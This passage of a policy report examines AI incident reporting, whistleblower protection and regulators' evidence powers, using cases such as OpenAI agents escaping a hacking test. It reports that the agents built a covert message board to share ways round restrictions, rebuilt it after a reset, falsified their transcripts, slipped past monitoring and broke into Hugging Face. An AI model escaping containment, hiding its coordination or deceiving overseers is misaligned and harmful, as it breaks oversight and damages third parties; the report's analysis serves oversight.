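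## Incident reports, complaints and whistleblowers: learning that something went wrong

A register shows an authority which companies to watch, but not when something has gone wrong. The authority can learn that from the company, from outsiders who notice damage, or from insiders willing to talk. Compulsory reporting by AI companies is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of which reporting scheme suits which purpose, found that only China and the EU required such reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

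### From event to regulator

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The system ranks a man having a heart attack as a minor case, and he dies in the waiting room. The EU AI Act classes such systems as high-risk. The hospital, as deployer, must tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority. The provider must work out whether its system contributed to the death. Once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report to the authority in the country where the man died, no later than ten days after learning of the incident.

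A provider may need more than ten days to explain why a model was wrong about a patient, so the Act accepts an incomplete first report with a full one to follow, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could compromise a later examination. The authority has seven days to take suitable measures, such as a recall, and must inform the Commission.

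The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents partly as an early-warning system. If an AI system misjudges one patient, the error may be isolated, but six such cases across four countries suggest a fault in the product. Someone has to compare the six reports to notice this, so the reports need to describe events in consistent terms.

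| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where it happened | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover for most provider duties | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |
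| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same list; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident", usually involving death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable public authority | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
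| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty applies to few systems so far.

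The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without "undue delay", but it sets no number of days. Specific deadlines apply only to developers that sign a code of practice, a voluntary way to show how they comply. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

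In California every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so. The two law summaries described earlier disagree about when a loss of control counts as an incident. Under the statute it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the company whose model wrecked a database would not have to report that as a loss of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

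*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff explained how the events had unfolded. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) recounts that the agents had turned an internal package manager, a program for distributing code libraries, into a shared message board. When one agent found a way around the restrictions, it posted the method and others reused it. OpenAI reset the board and fixed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. About 1,200 agents were active, and 700 of them joined the attack.

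Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*, reported it to law enforcement before either it or OpenAI knew who was responsible. Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July. Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, that OpenAI needed several more days to realise that its own agent was behind the hack, and that the two companies did not discuss it until around 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies.

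OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Its technical report, published in August, disclosed that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had built monitoring for this purpose, but it missed the message board, which was discovered about two months later when unusual traffic caused an outage.

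Küsters attributes the failure more to the volume of records than to concealment. Some agents had written in their reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but nobody can read millions of such records. Suppose a company runs ten million test sessions and 1,000 of them contain a break-out. A monitor that catches 99% of the break-outs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions will produce 990 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident is of little use if the company cannot find the incident among the false alarms.

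How the EU found out is disputed. Benifei complained that the news came from a company blog post, but Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before publishing anything, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts may be true, because Benifei sits in the Parliament, while providers must report to the AI Office, which keeps such information confidential. The officials were better placed to know what their office had received, though they did not say how long before publication it arrived.

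### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI filed an official report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it is uncertain whether the law required it to. The fullest analysis is Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), which the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also published.

The first difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as the hospital's, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In the Hugging Face case, nobody died, the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is "serious harm to property", which in this law seems to mean harm to physical objects. On a literal reading, hundreds of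 agents can therefore break into a company without the provider having to report it.

Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD's public incident monitor logged the case as an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). That explanation was written by an AI and is not an official OECD view, but it shows how easily two trackers of "AI incidents" could count different things.

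The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which someone, or the model itself, copies them out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports the broader reading by requiring a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious breach. Herbosch finds this reading persuasive because the duty exists to tell regulators about large-scale risks they cannot see. However, neither document binds a court, and a judge could decide that the Commission has read the word "property" too broadly.

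The second difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems. Here, an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Küsters therefore concludes that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules.

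Herbosch disagrees, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the episode was under way but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The definition covers incidents that a model "indirectly" leads to, so Sol's involvement could bring the whole episode within the Act. A useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. Herbosch's is the better reading of the Hugging Face case, but it depends on Sol happening to be released before the compromise. If only the unreleased model had taken part, Küsters's conclusion would be hard to avoid.

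The Commission may not need to win this argument, because it could allege a breach of a different duty. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after requesting information in October. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

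California's law fits the case even less well. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in its recommendations for amending SB 53 that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm to have happened already. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and the catastrophic-risk category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Some of the agents at OpenAI did falsify their own transcripts, but the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company can easily persuade itself that it doesn't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model's training exceeded the law's compute threshold, either.

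Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has ordered officials to recommend a definition that covers such cases. LawAI proposes a list of observable events, including theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. Developers would have to report these events even if no one was harmed, and for any of their foundation models, including those below the threshold. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

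New York's legislature had already taken a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version would have counted a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, as a safety incident if the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

### What companies have reported so far

The public record is mostly spokespeople's answers to journalists. The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

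Other OpenAI incidents give some idea of what companies don't report. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Herbosch. OpenAI describes the agents' tasks as harmless and says it could not confirm that the agents tried to exploit security flaws. After independent researchers made the episode public in September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

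The third case involved a dormant German-language wiki, where OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found this one as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that the Commission confirmed a filing, but a later Euractiv article states that OpenAI did not report the wiki. The spokesperson's wording may have caused the confusion. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he acknowledges an incident report from OpenAI but does not say which incident it concerned, and the company had already filed one on Hugging Face.

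If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported the incident with an identified corporate victim but not at least two others that outsiders later exposed. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the duty to report narrowly. The law's wording allows for that reading, since nobody has shown that the wiki's takeover caused measurable harm. In September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, its term for models taking actions that nobody intended. The framework may lead to more disclosures, but the company can revise it at any time.

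A wider reporting duty would give regulators more reports to read. A LawAI article cites Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour. If there were 30,000 and one in a hundred met a broader definition, regulators would receive 300 reports, more than one per working day for a year. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. A sensible form would therefore separate events that need an immediate phone call from those that an analyst can group and study each month. It would also collect the same basic facts each time: the model, its tools and permissions, what it did, and who noticed and how.

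The authority also needs to pass on what it learns. California officials can share reports within government, but not with other developers whose models may have the same fault. SB 53 also does not let them demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. EU law allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, so a report filed with the Commission could reach American officials even if US law did not require one.

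### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders exposed both the RubyGems and wiki incidents, so an authority that waits for companies to report will miss many others. Gao describes three other channels that the AI Office has opened.

Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool to allege a breach of rules that the AI Office enforces. Complainants have fewer rights under the AI Act than under data protection law, which lets them go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint or does not update them on it within three months. The AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account.

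Downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, have a separate channel for complaints. If a model's developer will not give a start-up selling a legal assistant the technical documentation the law requires, for example, the start-up can submit a complaint that identifies the rule and sets out the facts. Such a company knows the model better than most members of the public, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace.

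The whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI providers report in confidence. They may be the only outside source for an incident like the one at OpenAI, where an internal team saw the sandbox leaking weeks before the break-in. An engineer who had doubts about the response could have told the AI Office in June, although its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

If only five people knew about a problem, their employer may work out who reported it even when the report is confidential. The EU's Whistleblower Directive therefore forbids retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.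 However, national courts apply these rules, and many of the people who know the most work in San Francisco. An engineer there could use the tool but might not be able to get her job back through a European court.

Her main protection would come from California's SB 53, which forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Others depend on general state law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. That leaves a gap, because SB 53 sets few minimum safety standards, and a developer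 can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned. If the pilot reported within ten days and the mistake was inadvertent, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports and send out warnings when they see a hazard. The system has collected more than two million reports, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt.

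The protection works because it changes what a reporter stands to lose, and the same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose an AI developer has had an incident that would bring a €50 million fine, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out without its help. If silence would add a further €30 million, keeping quiet costs on average

0.2 × (€50 million + €30 million) = €16 million.

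If a fine is certain to follow, reporting costs €50 million, so a company that cares only about money won't report. The authority could change that by raising the chance of discovery above 62.5%, which would be very difficult, or by cutting the fine for prompt and honest reporters to less than €16 million. If it cut the fine to €10 million, the company would have less reason to prevent the incident. A fine of €15 million would still make reporting worthwhile and would weaken the deterrent only a little.

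EU rules give companies only limited protection when they report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but reporting does not protect the company from a fine for whatever the report reveals. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions.

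Giving AI developers full immunity for what they report, on the aviation model, would be a mistake. A pilot usually reports her own slip, and has a licence and a livelihood at stake. An AI developer is a large company that decided how to run the test, holds nearly all the evidence and may gain commercially from taking risks. NASA, which receives the pilots' reports, also has no power to punish them, whereas the AI Office both receives incident reports and imposes fines. Developers might report more near misses to a separate body, but serious incidents would still need to go to the regulator.

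Küsters draws a different lesson from aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes on test flights as well as commercial ones because new designs are most likely to fail in testing. The EU's exemption leaves out AI testing, the stage when developers try out their models' most dangerous abilities.

Medicine has a long record of getting useful warnings from poor data. Doctors miss or ignore most side effects. When Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006, the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94%. Analysts can still find a signal because reports use a common vocabulary. They compare how often a problem appears among the reports for one drug with how often it appears among the reports for all the others:

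reporting ratio = (share of the drug's reports naming the problem) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports naming it).

If 20 of 200 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. This does not prove that the drug damages livers, but the regulator can use it to decide what to investigate.

The same calculation would be much less reliable for frontier models. There are thousands of medicines, and a pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year. Only a few companies make frontier models, they replace them every few months, and an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and permissions its user gives it. By the time analysts had 200 comparable reports on one model, its developer might have withdrawn it. For AI, a thorough investigation of a single escape will often be more useful than a statistical pattern.

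Medicine also has observers who are independent of the manufacturer. A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing harm can report it without asking the company that makes it. Users and downstream companies can likewise report problems with a model on sale, but until a model that runs only inside its developer's offices breaks into someone else's computer, nobody outside the company can observe what it does.

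## Obtaining evidence: records, compulsory requests and access to models

An authority can learn from a report or complaint that something may have gone wrong. To prove a breach, investigators need evidence, and the company under investigation usually holds nearly all of it.

### What investigators need to prove

Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself, and his sister complains to the authorities with a screenshot. An investigator who types the same words into the chatbot a month later may get a sensible reply. That proves little, because the company may have updated the model in the meantime. Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, since its output is partly random.

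An investigator examining an AI model's reply has to establish which version of the model produced it. The product's name is not enough, since a company can replace the underlying model without renaming the product. Engineers can identify a version by running its parameters through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one parameter does. The investigator also needs the conversation log, the hidden instructions the company gave the model, and the settings of any safety filters.

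Those records show what happened, but whether the company broke the law often depends on what it knew beforehand. Training-data records may reveal that the company trained the model on posts from forums that encourage self-harm. Test results may show that engineers had already seen the problem, and emails or minutes may show who decided to release the model anyway.

Even test results can mislead someone who does not know how the company produced them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI measured the model's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. This choice is defensible but can make the model look more capable than it is. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make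 such judgements. Each provider would explain its choices under the same headings, so officials could compare them.

### How long the records last

The EU AI Act requires two main kinds of record. Technical documentation describes how a company built and tested a system or model. For a general-purpose model, it covers the design, training methods, data, computation and test results, although providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Logs record what a system did while running, and high-risk systems must produce them automatically.

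| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Six months, unless another law sets a different period |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Provider that has signed the code of practice; EU representative of a foreign provider | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
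| Unredacted originals of safety documents published under California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Five years |

The gap between ten years and six months can leave investigators without evidence about individual decisions. Suppose an employer's ranking tool rejects an applicant in January, and in September she learns that the tool seems to mark down women who have taken career breaks. The employer may have lawfully deleted the logs in July. An investigator could still find out how the provider designed the tool, but perhaps not how it scored her. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so many deployers can keep logs for an even shorter time.

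The automatic logging duty does not cover general-purpose models themselves, so evidence of an episode like the Hugging Face break-in comes mostly from logs the developer chose to create. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, so a reliable log has to come from separate software that the agent cannot alter.

Updates destroy evidence too, because the Act does not expressly require a provider to keep the parameters of old versions. Doing so would be cheap. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up

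(4 × 10¹¹) × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes.

Storing an 800-gigabyte copy of a model costs $16 a month at two cents per gigabyte, a typical price for cloud storage. The company would also have to keep the software that runs the model and protect the extra copy from theft. Even so, a duty to preserve every released version for several years would cost little compared with training one.

Conversation logs are harder to justify keeping because they contain private information. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.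 Such a sample can show how often a model does something, but it is unlikely to contain the specific conversation a complainant needs.

### Articles 91, 92 and 93

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models start with requests for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. It must also warn the provider of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer is also punishable.

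Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the documents leave doubt about whether the provider complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or by other technical means, including access to source code. The article does not mention a model's weights (its parameters), but its wording seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

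Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An AI Office that could not carry out a convincing evaluation would therefore lose this power.

These powers are weakest before a model's release because the Act exempts research and testing. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes this exemption as a structural loophole. A provider could answer questions about its commercial models but argue that the law does not cover the records of an internal model.

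### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. He found that the AI Office expected providers to have decided whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

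Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not question every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

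Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In an October interview, she named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). The Chinese companies will be an important test because the Commission has less influence over a provider with few European customers or assets.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A missing summary is one of the easiest breaches to prove, because officials can confirm it without access to the model.

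Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, although it must not give misleading answers. The Commission can then make an answer compulsory by formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which a company can be fined if it does not answer a second request. The Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second one, so waiting for a second request may be a matter of procedure or restraint.

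*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computation and test results.

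The signatories are right that questionnaires are weak. A fine for false answers discourages lying, but a company can still answer wrongly because it doesn't know about a problem. OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' message board for about two months, so an honest answer about the number of incidents in June would still have been wrong.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began with a similar demand for documents when it sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety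 incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The FTC enforces a ban on deception, so it makes sense for it to ask for marketing materials. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own tests showed them failing, the FTC could use the contradiction as evidence without needing a technical standard for safe AI.

The FTC can also compel people to testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Investigators can ask a witness why she approved a release and follow up if her answer is evasive. Article 91 lets the AI Office request documents and information, but gives it no comparable power to question executives under oath.

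The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to seek a court order. In its demands, the FTC normally tells recipients to suspend routine deletion of documents.

A power to demand evidence can also be misused politically, because answering 50 pages of questions is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic received the demand for testimony on the day it was pitching its shares to investors. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company seemed to confirm a warning in its share prospectus that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The FTC had sent OpenAI a document request of the same length, which is evidence against disproportionate scrutiny but does not rule it out.

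### What each kind of access can show

Officials need access to a model to see how it behaves, because questionnaires and subpoenas for documents can't show them this. The right kind of access depends on the question they are trying to answer.

| Access | A question it can answer | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the public product | Does it give harmful replies to these prompts? | How often users send such prompts; what caused the reply |
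| Querying a version without safeguards | What could someone do with the model after getting round its filters? | How well the filters work; what the company knew |
| Inspecting the weights | Is this the version under investigation, and can retraining bring out hidden abilities? | How people use the model; why the company released it |
| Reading internal documents | What did the company know, and who decided? | Anything nobody wrote down or handed over |
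| Working inside the company | Do the records match what staff do and say? | Anything staff conceal from the evaluators |

Hadfield uses self-harm to explain the limits of querying a model from outside. An auditor can send a chatbot a set of test prompts through its API and count the harmful replies. The harm to the public, though, depends on

harmful replies per week = conversations per week × share about self-harm × rate of harmful replies.

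The auditor can estimate only the last figure, the rate of harmful replies. If she sends 3,000 prompts and gets no harmful reply, the statistical "rule of three" lets her be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000, provided her prompts resemble those of real users. A service with 100 million conversations a week could still give up to 100 harmful replies a week if 0.1% of conversations are about self-harm, or up to 1,000 if 1% are. Only the company has the logs needed to determine that share. OpenAI published a related figure in October 2025, saying that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

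The auditor also cannot tell whether a safe reply came from the model's training or from a filter added afterwards, so she does not know what a regulator should require. The company may change the model after the test, or route her prompts to a different model from the one most users get. Hadfield concludes that many evaluations need access to the models and to the processes companies use to produce them.

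When a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal doesn't show whether it could. Evaluators can find out by testing a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. If they have the model's weights, they can also retrain it to see whether an ability comes back, or examine its internal calculations for signs of what it is doing. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly for these reasons.

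More technical access does not always produce better evidence. An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would learn more from the agents' logs, the June alert and the messages between the engineers who let the evaluation continue than from hundreds of billions of model parameters.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public example of access from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR conceded that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review, but it could still disagree with the company. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report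 on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence of risk (METR, 2026).

In a later, much closer examination, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

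METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was a combined index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

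Outsiders can partly check what difference access made, because Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

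Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot examine most of the evidence for its main finding. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

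These terms are better than silent editing because readers at least know that something is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it. The assessment is therefore good reason to think that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but weaker support for any particular figure.

### Evaluators inside the company

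METR's work became part of a larger plan. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and see what its own staff see. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company said evaluators should know how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the developer they assess.

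Anthropic gives six METR employees company equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. It has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. These redactions can, in effect, remove the evidence for a published conclusion. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

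Embedded evaluators can notice problems that nobody would think to ask about in a questionnaire. An evaluator in OpenAI's offices in late May, for example, might have heard that models were reaching the open internet and asked why the test was still running. But a company can withdraw voluntary access. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic had denied the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model only days before Amodei made his commitment.

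In October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work alongside developers while models are built and tested. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, argued in December that voluntary commitments from companies are not enough.

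The proposal would cover the period before release, when the AI Act is weakest, but it would almost certainly need a new law. EU officials also cannot enforce European law in San Francisco without American consent. The EU could instead make access a condition of selling in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to foreign drug factories. It cannot force an inspection, but it can stop a factory's products at the border if the owner refuses one.

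Inspectors who stay for years may start to see problems the way their hosts do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits their postings to seven years for this reason. Staffing would also be a constraint, because placing permanent teams the size of METR's in ten companies would take 25 people, more than half the number in the AI Office's safety unit.

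It would also be safer if the embedded team could observe development but not stop it, because engineers will speak less freely to someone who can halt their project immediately. The team could report to officials elsewhere, who would hear the company's reply before deciding whether to stop development.

### Protecting secrets while checking claims

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and rivals would gain from learning how a company trains its models. But secrecy can also hide a breach of the rules, so a company has a conflict of interest if it alone decides what to withhold.

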